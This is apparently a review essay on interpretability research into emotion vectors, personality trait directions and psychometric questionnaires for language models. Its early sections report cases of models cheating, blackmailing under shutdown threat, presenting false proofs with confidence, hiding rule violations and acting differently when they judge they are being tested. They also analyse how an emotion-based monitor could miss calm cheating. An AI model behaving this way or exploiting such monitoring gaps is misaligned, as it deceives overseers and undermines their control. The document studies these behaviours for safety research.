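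The link between failure and desperation also appeared in Mythos Preview. In one session, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" reading rose as its attempts failed, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and jumped again when it doubted that this would work. Near the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. In another session, a tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. "Frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted an apology. The researchers observed these sessions without steering them.

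### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) sets out two explanations for these results. Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, worked from Anthropic's published findings.

According to the functional-emotions hypothesis, the model has internal states that work somewhat like human emotions and cause its behaviour. Desperation, for example, would narrow the range of actions the model considers and push it toward extreme measures.

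According to the situational-context hypothesis, the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options it has left, whether anyone is monitoring it, and whether an action can be undone. It then does what usually follows in text about similar situations. Emotion vectors respond because people describe situations in emotional language, and often use "desperate" for someone with few options left. But the vectors capture only the part of the situation that people describe with emotion words.

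The argument depends on how researchers make the vectors. A vector computed from stories about desperate characters includes whatever those stories share, whether the feeling or the predicament. If a feature of the situation is perpendicular to all 171 emotion vectors, no emotion reading will detect it.

A model with only two numbers in each activation shows how steering could still work. Suppose the first number measures how few options the model has left and the second measures how distressed the text sounds. The model's tendency to cheat equals the first number, so distress has no effect on it. Desperate characters usually have few options and also sound distressed, so their stories give a vector with both components:

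*e* = (0.8, 0.6)

This vector has length 1. Steering with strength *α* adds 0.8*α* to the first number, and therefore to the tendency to cheat. A push of 2 along the emotion vector raises the tendency by 1.6, which is 80% of the effect of an equal push along the direction that actually drives cheating. The effect also grows with the strength of the push and reverses when the push is reversed, as a researcher would expect if desperation caused cheating.

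A monitor based on the same vector can nevertheless fail. Its reading is 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second:

| State of the model | Few options | Distress | Emotion reading | Tendency to cheat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cornered and distressed | 3 | 4 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Cornered but composed | 3 | −4 | 0 | 3 |
| Distressed, with plenty of options | 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 0 |

An alarm set to go off at 2 would catch the first case, miss the second and give a false alarm on the third.

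In a real model, the match between the emotion vector and the true cause could be much looser. Gemma's activations have 4,608 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.015 in absolute value. An emotion vector with a similarity of only 0.2 to the true cause would have more than ten times the effect of a typical random vector, although 96% of its squared length would lie in directions perpendicular to that cause.

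Successful steering therefore shows that some component of the "desperate" vector affects cheating, but not that this component is an emotion. The calculation also does not show that the real vectors are proxies, because the example assumed that distress has no effect.

### Evidence for each hypothesis

The system card contains direct evidence that representations of a situation can affect behaviour. Anthropic's researchers made one vector by contrasting prompts in which an AI agent realises it is being tested with prompts in which it does not, and another by contrasting prompts with and without monitoring. Subtracting these vectors from an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Changes in power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Random vectors had smaller effects on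 misbehaviour.

This result fits Peiris's hypothesis well, because being tested is a feature of a situation and no common emotion word refers to it. But it does not show that the "desperate" vector affects behaviour only because it stands in for a situation. The projection argument also applies to the testing vector, whose effect could come partly from something that accompanies being tested, such as caution.

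Peiris mainly argues that a single mechanism can explain all the results. People associate having no way forward with desperation, and having a clear path and the right tools with confidence. A model in either situation is led to a different kind of misbehaviour, so negative emotions can precede cheating and positive emotions can precede destruction. Peiris also points out that the vectors for "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model more careful, which would make sense if both pushed it toward representing its situation as risky.

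A defender of functional emotions can reply that unpleasant emotions, such as fear and anger, also affect people in different ways. Desperation could make a model take risks, while paranoia could make it check its work. The blackmail results fit this reply. "Desperate" and "nervous" are both unpleasant and tense, but increasing "desperate" and reducing "nervous" both led to more blackmail. This is evidence against the theory that valence alone determines behaviour, but functional emotions do not require that theory.

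Peiris answers that if any emotion can have any effect, the hypothesis becomes hard to test. That is fair, and Anthropic's surprise at the effect of positive emotions shows that its expectations were unreliable. But the situational hypothesis has the same weakness, because "the model does what fits its situation" can explain almost any result after the fact. Peiris also names several situational dimensions without measuring them. Supporters of either view could make it testable by predicting the effect of each vector before anyone steers with it.

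The argument from "perfectionist" and "paranoia" also proves less than Peiris suggests. Both vectors made the model deliberate more, and deliberation reduced destructive actions. But two different states could both increase deliberation, just as worry and professional pride can both lead someone to reread a contract.

Both hypotheses can explain the rise in "satisfied" during the false proof. Peiris regards it as anomalous for the functional emotions hypothesis, since the model had achieved nothing. But satisfaction depends on what people believe they have achieved, and they are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

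The strongest reply is that the two hypotheses may not be fully separable. Appraisal theories hold that an emotion depends on how a person judges a situation, including how much control they have over it. On these theories, representing oneself as having almost no options left is part of being desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions loosely enough that a vector could include information about the situation and still count as one.

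Sparse autoencoder features do not divide neatly into emotions and situations either. In one training episode, Mythos Preview emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them, and a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The label combines feelings with the kind of situation that causes them.

The two hypotheses are hardest to tell apart for desperation, because the word implies so much about the situation. They are easier to tell apart for monitoring or irreversibility, which can occur with many emotions or with none.

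### Does composed cheating count against emotions?

Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, increasing it should have made Claude visibly desperate. This would follow if an emotion always showed in what a model writes, but people can act out of desperation while choosing their words carefully. The same vector produced frantic text in the blackmail runs, though programming tasks may encourage a more composed style than the threat of shutdown does. The lack of visible distress was also observed in transcripts of only one task, so it may not hold for the other six.

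The results for "calm" and "desperate" can differ without contradiction, because moving away from "calm" is not the same as moving toward "desperate". In the blackmail test, too, steering away from "calm" gave the more panicked text. The "calm" vector may contain more about how a speaker sounds, and the "desperate" vector more about a goal slipping out of reach.

Composed cheating does not clearly favour the situational hypothesis either. In the two-number model, pushing along the emotion vector makes the text more distressed and cheating more likely. To explain composed text, Peiris would have to assume that the real vector has only a small distress component, or that this component has little effect on how Claude writes code, and a supporter of functional emotions can assume the same.

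Peiris also reverses the result when discussing how to make models safer, writing that steering toward desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour. Cheating actually rose sharply, while the tone in the example stayed composed. Peiris uses the reversed result to argue that steering toward calm may change only how a model sounds, but in Sonnet 4.5 steering toward calm also reduced cheating and blackmail.

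Cheating in a calm tone is therefore weak evidence against functional emotions, though it is better evidence against relying on a model's tone. An overseer who looked for panic in the text would have missed the cheating in the "desperate" example.

### Reading both kinds of signal

The system card also describes two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version. Its researchers examined the episodes with sparse-autoencoder features and an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in ordinary words. As the model covered up what it had done, features they had labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" were active.

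Peiris notes that the card gives no emotion-vector readings for these episodes and proposes applying both tools to the same text. This is practical because Anthropic had already used both on the model's answers to questions about its own circumstances.

If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, Peiris would conclude that the important structure lies outside the emotion vectors. A monitor that tracked only desperation or panic would then miss concealment, so developers would need to track the concealment features themselves. If the emotion readings rise and fall with those features, an emotion-based monitor might have caught the episodes. One episode is particularly useful for this comparison because the verbaliser described excitement while the model was breaking the rule but used purely strategic language during the cover-up.

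Researchers would learn more from the test about monitoring than about which hypothesis is right. A flat reading could mean that concealment is unemotional, which would not rule out desperation as a cause of cheating. Nor would a strong reading rule out the situational hypothesis, since Peiris expects situations and emotion words to be partly correlated. Because the test covers only two episodes, researchers would also need ordinary sessions for comparison before they could call any reading flat.

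Peiris suggests a second comparison that needs no new episodes. Anthropic found that the emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with cosine similarities of about 0.13. Researchers could make the same comparison for the concealment features. But a feature with low similarity to every vector can still lie within the space they span, because many small overlaps can add up. Researchers should instead measure how much of the feature a combination of all 171 vectors can reproduce, and compare the result with chance. In a model of Gemma's size, 171 vectors with their mean removed would capture about 3.7% of a random direction's squared length.

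For sessions in which the model repeatedly failed, Peiris proposes adding sparse-autoencoder features to the emotion readings. If reward-hacking features became active before or as "desperate" rose, Peiris would treat desperation as a correlate of the situation. Researchers would need unsmoothed readings to check this, because Anthropic's published curves average over 500 or 2,000 tokens, which could hide the order. Even a clear order would leave the cause uncertain, since a model might consider a shortcut early and take it only after becoming desperate.

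In the system card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes destructive actions and that its internals indicate it is aware of transgressing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a review, using interpretability tools, of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts, the reviewers judged that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little indication of how this awareness changes behaviour. A monitor would need to detect such awareness under either hypothesis, and a list of emotion words is an indirect way to look for it.

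Steering could separate the hypotheses more directly if researchers varied emotion and situation independently. They could write stories about a cheerful gambler down to the last chip and a panicking student who still has weeks to finish an essay. They could then use such stories to compute a vector for having few options, remove that direction from the "desperate" vector, and steer with the remainder. In the two-number model, the remainder is (0, 0.6), which makes the text more distressed but has no effect on cheating. If the remainder of Claude's "desperate" vector still increased cheating, a lack of options could not fully explain the effect.

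## Personality traits in activations: five directions or two

The emotion studies mostly began with a list of words and then checked whether the leading components matched valence and arousal. Many personality studies begin with the Big Five and look for one direction in a model's activations for each trait. Geng and colleagues began with hundreds of traits and found that the trait vectors differed most along two axes, which they call intellectual competence and social warmth.

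### Looking for five

To find a direction for extraversion, a researcher needs activations from many personalities whose extraversion is known. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got them by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play 406 fictional characters. For example, the model answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as Tony Soprano and explained each answer in character. The answers gave Soprano five trait scores. Frising and Balcells then used the explanations as a description of his personality, gave it to the model with ten general questions, such as what the primary colours are, and recorded the model's activations.

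For each trait and layer, they used linear regression to find the direction *w* that best predicted the score:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the average activation for all characters with the same score, and *b* is a constant. Ten items per trait, each scored from 1 to 5, allow only 41 different totals, but each activation has 8,192 numbers, so a good fit would mean little, as with the fitted arousal axis. Better evidence comes from new material, where the directions separated adjectives that go with a high score on a trait from adjectives that go with a low one, most clearly in the middle and later layers.

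Changing behaviour was harder. Frising and Balcells showed the model ten statements, half of them extraverted and half introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices between extraverted and introverted statements, although half of the statements came from the questionnaire used to find the direction. Steering had no visible effect when the prompt also described an outgoing character, and it had little effect on the model's answers to open questions.

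The researchers also computed the directions along which the activations varied most. These were nearly perpendicular to the trait directions and did not steer the model reliably. The Big Five were readable in Llama's activations but did not account for the largest differences in them, even though the researchers had chosen the texts to vary in personality.

In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (April 2026), Harada and Hamada looked for individual neurons instead of directions. They showed several open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, 60 questionnaire items and asked which Big Five trait each item described, with the five names listed in the prompt. A probe could identify the trait starting about a fifth of the way through the network.

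They then picked out the neurons that responded most selectively to each trait's items. For example, to make the model treat an item about conscientiousness as one about extraversion, they set the extraversion neurons to very high values and the conscientiousness neurons to very low ones. For some traits, this switched the probe's prediction to the target trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own answer switched at most about half the time, even though they changed the top 30% of neurons for each trait, and it often switched to extraversion when the target was another trait. They tested only how the model names the trait that a sentence describes, which reveals little about the model's own personality.

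Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, had more success changing behaviour. They searched a sparse autoencoder for features that were active on, for example, extraverted reactions to a situation but not on introverted reactions to the same one. Steering an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with one such feature raised the share of extraverted choices in a set of everyday dilemmas from 45% to 66%, and steering the other way lowered it to 40%. The openness feature had little effect. The share of open choices was 52% without steering, 54% with steering one way and 52% with steering the other. The researchers used the Big Five to decide which features to look for, and they note that they tested no other trait system.

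### Why finding five proves little

Regression and the difference of means return a direction for any trait a researcher names. If the model represents the trait word's meaning, the direction will probably also separate new examples and have some effect when used for steering. All of this can happen even if the model's representation of character is not organised around that trait.

In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the difference of means to role-played characters who scored high or low on each of the eight functions in Carl Jung's theory of psychological types, such as introverted thinking and extraverted feeling. Jung's theory has much less scientific support than the Big Five, but steering changed the questionnaire score for all eight functions in all three models they tested. The arrangement of the vectors also resembled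 Jung's scheme. The two thinking vectors lay close together, as did the two feeling vectors, while the introverted and extraverted forms of sensing and intuition pointed in opposite directions.

Zai and colleagues say their results are not evidence for Jungian theory. The same caution should apply to the Big Five, because a method that finds eight directions for Jung's functions cannot show that five is the right number.

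The relations among the five directions might be more informative, but they depend on the method. Frising and Balcells found little overlap between their directions, while Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found substantial overlap in two smaller models. Both results could come from the same model. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, one for agreeableness and one for conscientiousness, which vary equally and correlate at 0.5 across characters:

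| Method | Agreeableness direction | Conscientiousness direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Regression | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |

Regression finds the number that predicts each score. The difference of means for a trait also includes whatever tends to accompany that trait. For agreeableness, this includes conscientiousness, because agreeable characters in this example are usually conscientious too.

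Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether removing the overlap would let them steer one trait at a time. A judge model rated the steered text on each trait from 1 to 5. In Llama 3 8B, text steered toward openness scored 3.1 points higher on openness and 3.5 points lower on neuroticism than text steered away from it. After they made the five vectors exactly perpendicular, it still scored 2.9 points higher on openness and 3.0 points lower on neuroticism, and the text had become less fluent. They suggest that these changes are "movements along a broader social axis" rather than along one trait.

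The judge model could also cause some of this link between traits. People who like someone tend to rate that person well on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge model may do the same with pleasant, articulate text, rating it as open, agreeable and calm. Whether the link comes from the steered model or the judge, the experiment does not support the existence of five independent traits.

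Harada and Hamada found very little overlap among the neurons for different traits. This is limited evidence that the traits are independent, because their method selects neurons that separate one trait from the other four. A neuron that responds to both agreeableness and conscientiousness is therefore unlikely to rank high for either. Harada and Hamada acknowledge this and suggest searching for neurons that respond to several traits.

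### Starting from hundreds of traits

The human data in Geng and colleagues' study come from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly–brave. About 3.4 million raters gave 77 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales. Geng and colleagues dropped scales about things like age and occupation, and scales on which few characters had strong ratings. They then averaged each character's ratings on each scale, typically about 26 ratings, and correlated every pair of scales across 2,000 characters. When they split the raters randomly into two halves, the two resulting tables of correlations correlated at 0.998, so the pattern in the human ratings is very reliable.

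Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten situations for each scale in which people at its two ends would act differently. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct then wrote what it would do in each situation while playing a character whom the volunteers had rated near one end. For example, one prompt told Qwen it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. Five characters per end, each responding three times to each situation, gave 150 responses per end. GPT-4.1-mini scored how clearly each response showed the trait, and the researchers kept only the clear ones.

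They computed one vector per scale from these responses, then correlated every pair of vectors to get the model's table. In all, 385 scales had enough clear responses at both ends.

The Mantel correlation between the two tables is 0.77, so one accounts for nearly 60% of the variation in the other. To remove near-synonyms, Geng and colleagues linked any two scales whose human correlation was at least 0.8 in absolute value, treated every chain of links as one group, and dropped all pairs within a group. This removed about a fifth of the pairs and lowered the correlation to 0.71.

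The test is stricter than it sounds. For that many pairs to disappear, the largest group must have contained at least 81 of the 385 scales, far too many to all be synonyms. Much of what it removed was therefore ordinary similarity between different traits, and synonyms can explain only a small part of the match.

Agreement was strongest for scales that show clearly in behaviour, such as empath–psychopath. It was close to zero for Coke–Pepsi, a scale that makes sense mainly to fans, and slightly negative for activist–nonpartisan.

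### Competence and warmth

The first principal component of the 385 vectors explains 37% of their variance and the second explains 22%. The scales with the largest weights on the first component include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, deep–shallow and precise–vague. Those with the largest weights on the second include warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, kind–cruel and joyful–miserable.

Geng and colleagues compare this with a 1968 study of how people form impressions of one another. Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues collected judgements of how similar trait words are and used them to map the words, with similar ones close together. Good and bad social traits lay at opposite ends of one axis, and good and bad intellectual traits at opposite ends of another. Later psychologists called these dimensions warmth and competence. Geng and colleagues' procedure did not specify which traits belong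 together, although both the volunteers and Qwen were describing impressions of characters, which is what Rosenberg studied.

Two axes do not necessarily contradict five factors. Warmth and competence describe very broad impressions, while the Big Five make finer distinctions. Personality researchers also usually keep several factors and rotate them until each groups related traits, whereas the leading components here are unrotated. Geng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Joseph Suh and colleagues, who analysed the probabilities a model assigned to personality adjectives and recovered factors corresponding to the Big Five. Five factors can therefore appear in a model's output without anyone building a separate vector for each.

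The match with Rosenberg is still fairly specific, because psychologists have another way to reduce the Big Five to two dimensions. Harada and Hamada explain that agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together in people's scores, as do extraversion and openness. Qwen's first component instead groups "diligent", a sign of conscientiousness, with "knowledgeable" and "deep", which are closer to openness. Qwen's arrangement looks more like the one people use to judge others than the one found in Big Five scores.

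But the names come from reading lists of scales, which is a looser check than correlating components with independent ratings, as Hollowell did for emotion. In *Archetypometrics*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues analysed the same volunteers' ratings on 464 of the scales, without any language model, and found six main dimensions. They named the first two fool–hero and angel–demon, which resemble competence and warmth, but they also count a third, traditionalist–adventurer, as primary. *Ousiometrics* (2021), from the same research programme, relates the three to power, danger and structure. The researchers also find that the six dimensions cover the Big Five.

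In Qwen, the third component explains less than 10% of the variance, so the model may give less weight to the traditionalist–adventurer difference than people do. Since the human and model analyses used largely the same scales, researchers could compare the components directly instead of by name.

Two components don't describe everything in Qwen's vectors, since explaining 90% of the variance takes 21. When Geng and colleagues removed the first component from every vector, the match with the human table was still 0.61. Much of the agreement therefore lies outside the competence axis, though removing warmth as well would be a harder test.

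The size of the competence component may partly reflect writing style. Scales that describe how someone uses words, such as small-vocabulary–big-vocabulary, vague–precise and factual–exaggerating, have large weights on it. The vectors come from text that Qwen wrote in character, so a difference between careful and casual prose would affect many of them at once. If the researchers had recorded activations while Qwen read neutral descriptions of what characters did, warmth might have been the largest component.

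### What could inflate the match

The most obvious concern is the characters named in the prompts, because Geng and colleagues chose them using the same human ratings. Suppose the volunteers rate the same few characters as both the kindest and the most generous. Those characters will appear in the prompts for both scales, and the two vectors will share whatever is distinctive about them, such as their accents or the worlds they live in. The human table will also show a high correlation between these two scales, so the two tables will agree partly because of the choice of characters.

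To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with prompts that named only the trait or only the character. The last column covers the 220 scales for which all three kinds of prompt worked.

| Prompt names | Usable scales, out of 402 | Correlation with the human table |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trait only | 255 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 | 0.707 |
| Both | 385 | 0.775 |

When the prompts name only traits, the model's table accounts for about 40% of the variation in the human table, compared with 60% when they name both traits and characters. Prompts that name only a character give a closer match than prompts that name only a trait, so the characters carry a lot of information about the human ratings.

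The figure without names is the safer estimate, but it may be somewhat low. Qwen often failed to act out harmful traits when the prompt named only the trait, so those vectors may be less accurate. The vectors also capture more than individual characters. When the researchers computed vectors for the same trait from different pairs of characters, their median correlation was 0.60, compared with almost zero for different traits.

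The judge model may also explain some of the agreement. The researchers kept only the responses that GPT-4.1-mini rated as clear, so they selected text that fits how another language model classifies each trait. Four people checked a sample. By majority vote, 79% of the responses the judge had kept showed the intended trait, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite. Stricter cut-offs hardly changed the match with the human table, but all the responses compared had already passed the original filter, so this can't show what the match would be without a judge.

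Finally, all the model's vectors come from one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues expect other systems trained on human language to develop the same two axes, but they didn't test any. The arousal axis was unstable in the emotion studies, which is a reason for caution.

### Reading characters from their own lines

Geng and colleagues tested the vectors on text that Qwen did not write, using quotations from 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. They ran each character's lines through the model, compared the average activation with all 385 trait vectors, and correlated the resulting profile with the volunteers' ratings of that character. The median correlation was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. For Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*, it was 0.77 on the 195 scales where the human and model tables agreed best.

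The lines contain almost no trait words like "cruel", so the model was not simply picking those up. But some of the agreement could come from what characters have in common. If most well-known characters are more interesting and more determined than average, a single typical profile would fit nearly all of them to some extent. The researchers tested significance by shuffling the scales, which destroys both this typical profile and any character-specific match, so the test can't separate the two. Pairing each character's lines with another character's ratings would show how much of the match is specific to the character.

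The vectors got some characters wrong. Aladdin scored as studious and disciplined because he talks cleverly, but the volunteers see him as a spontaneous goof-off. Little John scored as cold because he speaks bluntly, though the volunteers rate him as a warm companion to Robin Hood. The lawyer Denny Crane from *Boston Legal* sounds confident and scored as focused, although he is absent-minded and declining. Geng and colleagues conclude that the vectors pick up how characters present themselves in speech, which can differ from what they are like. The errors also suggest that Qwen was not just recognising famous characters and recalling their reputations, because then it would have got Aladdin right.

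### Representing a character and having one

When Qwen processes Michael Corleone's lines, its activations resemble those for ruthless characters, but Qwen has not become ruthless. Similarly, a kind novelist can understand cruelty well enough to write a convincing villain. Geng and colleagues' vectors and Frising and Balcells's both come from a model playing parts. They show how a model represents the characters of others, but not what character the model has when it isn't asked to play a part.

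A model may have a strong direction for a trait it rarely shows. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compares 53 traits in two open models, with and without steering. In one model, steering raised the scores for "hyperbolic" and "impolite" by more than 40 points but did not raise those for "respectful" and "dependable". The model was already respectful, so that score had little room to rise. A researcher who judged the model's personality by the vectors with the largest effects would have described the opposite of its normal behaviour.

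Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tried to measure a model's own level of each Big Five trait. They ran the model with a prompt that encouraged the trait, one that discouraged it and a neutral one. A judge scored the first two sets of answers, and the researchers measured how far the neutral activations lay along the line from the low end to the high end:

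score = low score + *c* × (high score − low score)

If the discouraged answers score 20, the encouraged ones score 90, and the neutral activations lie 60% of the way along (*c* = 0.6), the model's score is 62. These scores changed less than questionnaire scores when the researchers reworded the prompts.

Ma and colleagues at least aim to measure the model's own disposition rather than a part it plays. But both ends of their scale are performances, and the calculation ignores how far the neutral activations lie from the line between them. An assistant answering normally could differ from both performances in a way that matters more than its position between them, and still get a score of 62.

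Even a wide set of human scales has this problem. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), 22 models rated themselves on the 464 scales that Dodds and colleagues had analysed. The researchers placed the models on dimensions computed from the fictional characters, without recomputing those dimensions for the models. This method will miss any differences among models that do not also exist among fictional characters. To find such differences, researchers would have to record many models in ordinary use, without assigning them roles, and compute the leading components from the models themselves.

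## Personality questionnaires: the human factors go missing

Questionnaire studies record a model's answers, not its activations, so they can't show how the model represents a trait. Their advantage is that researchers can give a questionnaire to dozens of models, including closed ones, and use the answers to see how the models differ and whether human traits describe those differences. By contrast, researchers found trait directions in activations by having a single model play many characters.

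### What five factors look like

Factor analysis gives each statement in a questionnaire a loading on each factor, which is roughly the correlation between the two. When people answer the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard questionnaire with 60 statements, the loadings have a clean block structure. The statements about extraversion load strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the other four, and the same holds for each of the other traits. Reverse-worded statements, such as "I am introverted", load on the same factor with the opposite sign.

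A habit of agreeing with everything can destroy this pattern. Suppose each answer is the sum of a trait, which counts negatively for reversed statements, and a general tendency to agree:

answer = ± trait + agreement + noise

The covariance between two statements about the same trait is then the variance of agreement plus or minus the variance of the trait. For statements about unrelated traits, it is just the variance of agreement. The table compares respondents who differ mainly in their traits (variances of 1 and 0.2) with respondents who differ mainly in how readily they agree (0.2 and 1).

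| Pair of statements | Differ mainly in traits | Differ mainly in agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| outgoing, talkative | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| outgoing, reserved | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| outgoing, careful | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In the last column, every statement correlates positively with every other, even "outgoing" with "reserved". Researchers normally flip the scores of reversed statements before the analysis, so with respondents like these, the largest factor would separate reversed statements from the rest, regardless of their content.

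### The failures of 2023 and 2024

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first used a different Big Five questionnaire to measure the models' tendency to agree with statements. The score is about 0 for the average person and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. GPT-4 scored about 0.6, higher than 89% of a million human respondents, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

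They then gave the models the Big Five Inventory-2 and collected 100 completed questionnaires for each set-up. In two set-ups, the model answered as a briefly described character, such as someone who loves to hike. In the third, it had no character, and the researchers fixed its first answer to create some variation. No model produced the five blocks in any set-up, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between ordinary and reversed statements. The researchers concluded that the test lacks measurement invariance between people and these models.

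*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared HEXACO-60 answers from 365 people in the UK with 399 sets of answers from GPT-3.5 and 387 from GPT-4. The HEXACO-60 measures traits similar to the Big Five plus a sixth, honesty-humility. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some statements every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

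The human answers gave seven mostly sensible factors, though the expected six-factor model fitted even these answers only moderately well. The models' factors were mostly arbitrary. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed statements, as we would expect if the runs differed in how readily the model agreed. GPT-4 also had two small, sensible factors, one for honesty-humility and one for emotionality.

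The same study shows how average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at not getting what one feels entitled to. But its scores on these scales rose with its scores on honesty-humility (correlations of about 0.4), whereas in people they fall as honesty-humility rises. GPT-3.5 was therefore probably agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

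The HEXACO result is weaker evidence than it seems, because several hundred runs of one model are close to copies of a single respondent. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. Sühr and colleagues avoided this problem in the two set-ups with characters, but the five blocks were still missing. More recent studies compare many models or have a model answer as many different people.

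### Many models, or many simulated people

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, compared with about 8% if the scores were unrelated, and the second explained 12.0%. The first component correlated above 0.9, ignoring sign, with scores on questionnaires about subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and personality.

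The researchers call this the "Pinocchio dimension" because it partly reflects how willing a model is to claim an inner life. Models at one end agree more readily with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and mental images. GPT-5.4-Pro scored lowest, at −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. The researchers also had the models answer as a typical human, so that none had to claim experiences of its own. They then built a score from the statements on which the models differed less from one another when answering as a human than when answering as themselves. This score correlated with the dimension at 0.86.

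Willingness to claim an inner life is only part of the explanation. Psychology students rated 289 of the statements without seeing the models' answers. Their ratings of how socially desirable a statement is predicted its link to the component better than their ratings of inner-life content did. Together, the six properties they rated explained only 22% of the differences between statements. Because the study reduced each questionnaire to a single score, it could not have found five factors within a Big Five questionnaire. It does show that scores for supposedly different human traits largely move together across models. Lin describes a related problem, "factorial collapse", in which training a model to be agreeable pushes its answers toward one general factor.

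The Big Five do appear when models answer as particular people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus, filled in a Big Five questionnaire on behalf of specific individuals. The researchers used a method that sorts statements into groups, and it produced the five expected groups, which hardly changed when they resampled the data. So recent models can produce the human pattern, and they have learned which human traits go together. But the variation here comes from the people they imitate, so the result doesn't show how the models themselves differ.

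Even when models imitate people, the usual factors may not appear. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) repeated the experiment behind the HEXACO with simulated people who rated themselves on adjectives. Its five-factor solution consisted of introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and provincialism (adjectives such as "homespun" and "folksy"). It had no conscientiousness or neuroticism factor.

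Even a clear five-factor result would need a baseline, because the wording of the statements already contains some of the human structure. *semanticfa* (2026) applied factor analysis to 50 Big Five statements using no respondents, only a language model's measure of how similar the statements are in meaning. Three factors corresponded mainly to neuroticism, conscientiousness and openness, while the statements for extraversion and agreeableness mostly did not group together. The similarities correlated at 0.46 with the correlations among the answers of 874,434 people. A model that simply gave similar answers to similarly worded statements would therefore reproduce part of the Big Five.

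### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps the human factors go missing because the questions are about the wrong things. A questionnaire about parties and tidiness has no items on needless refusals or unrequested disclaimers, where assistants differ more obviously. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such behaviour and gave them to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

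Contreras began with twelve tendencies that researchers had already described in language models, such as flattery, hedging, over-refusal and long-windedness. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with four possible responses each. The statements describe behaviour and avoid words like "feel" and "enjoy". Each model answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

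The factor analysis used only the 240 statements. Contreras looked for factors in the first 15 runs and checked them in the other 15, weighting the runs so that each model counted once. Five factors came out, and 100 statements loaded clearly on one of them:

| Factor | Statements | A high score is meant to indicate |
|---|---:|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapting to the user and engaging |
| Deference | 26 | staying in scope and withholding judgement |
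| Guardedness | 16 | caution and refusing ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | 10 | originality and firm opinions |
| Verbosity | 19 | disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help |

The factors were very repeatable. Contreras measured this with Tucker's congruence, the cosine similarity between a factor's loadings in the two halves of the data, and found at least 0.957 for every factor. Values above 0.95 usually count as equivalence, but unrelated factors can also score this high. If all the loadings on a factor are positive, say between 0.4 and 0.8, two unrelated sets will typically have a congruence of about 0.96. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found this problem in practice. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of 37 models matched the human factors no better than chance, even where the congruence passed the usual threshold of 0.85.

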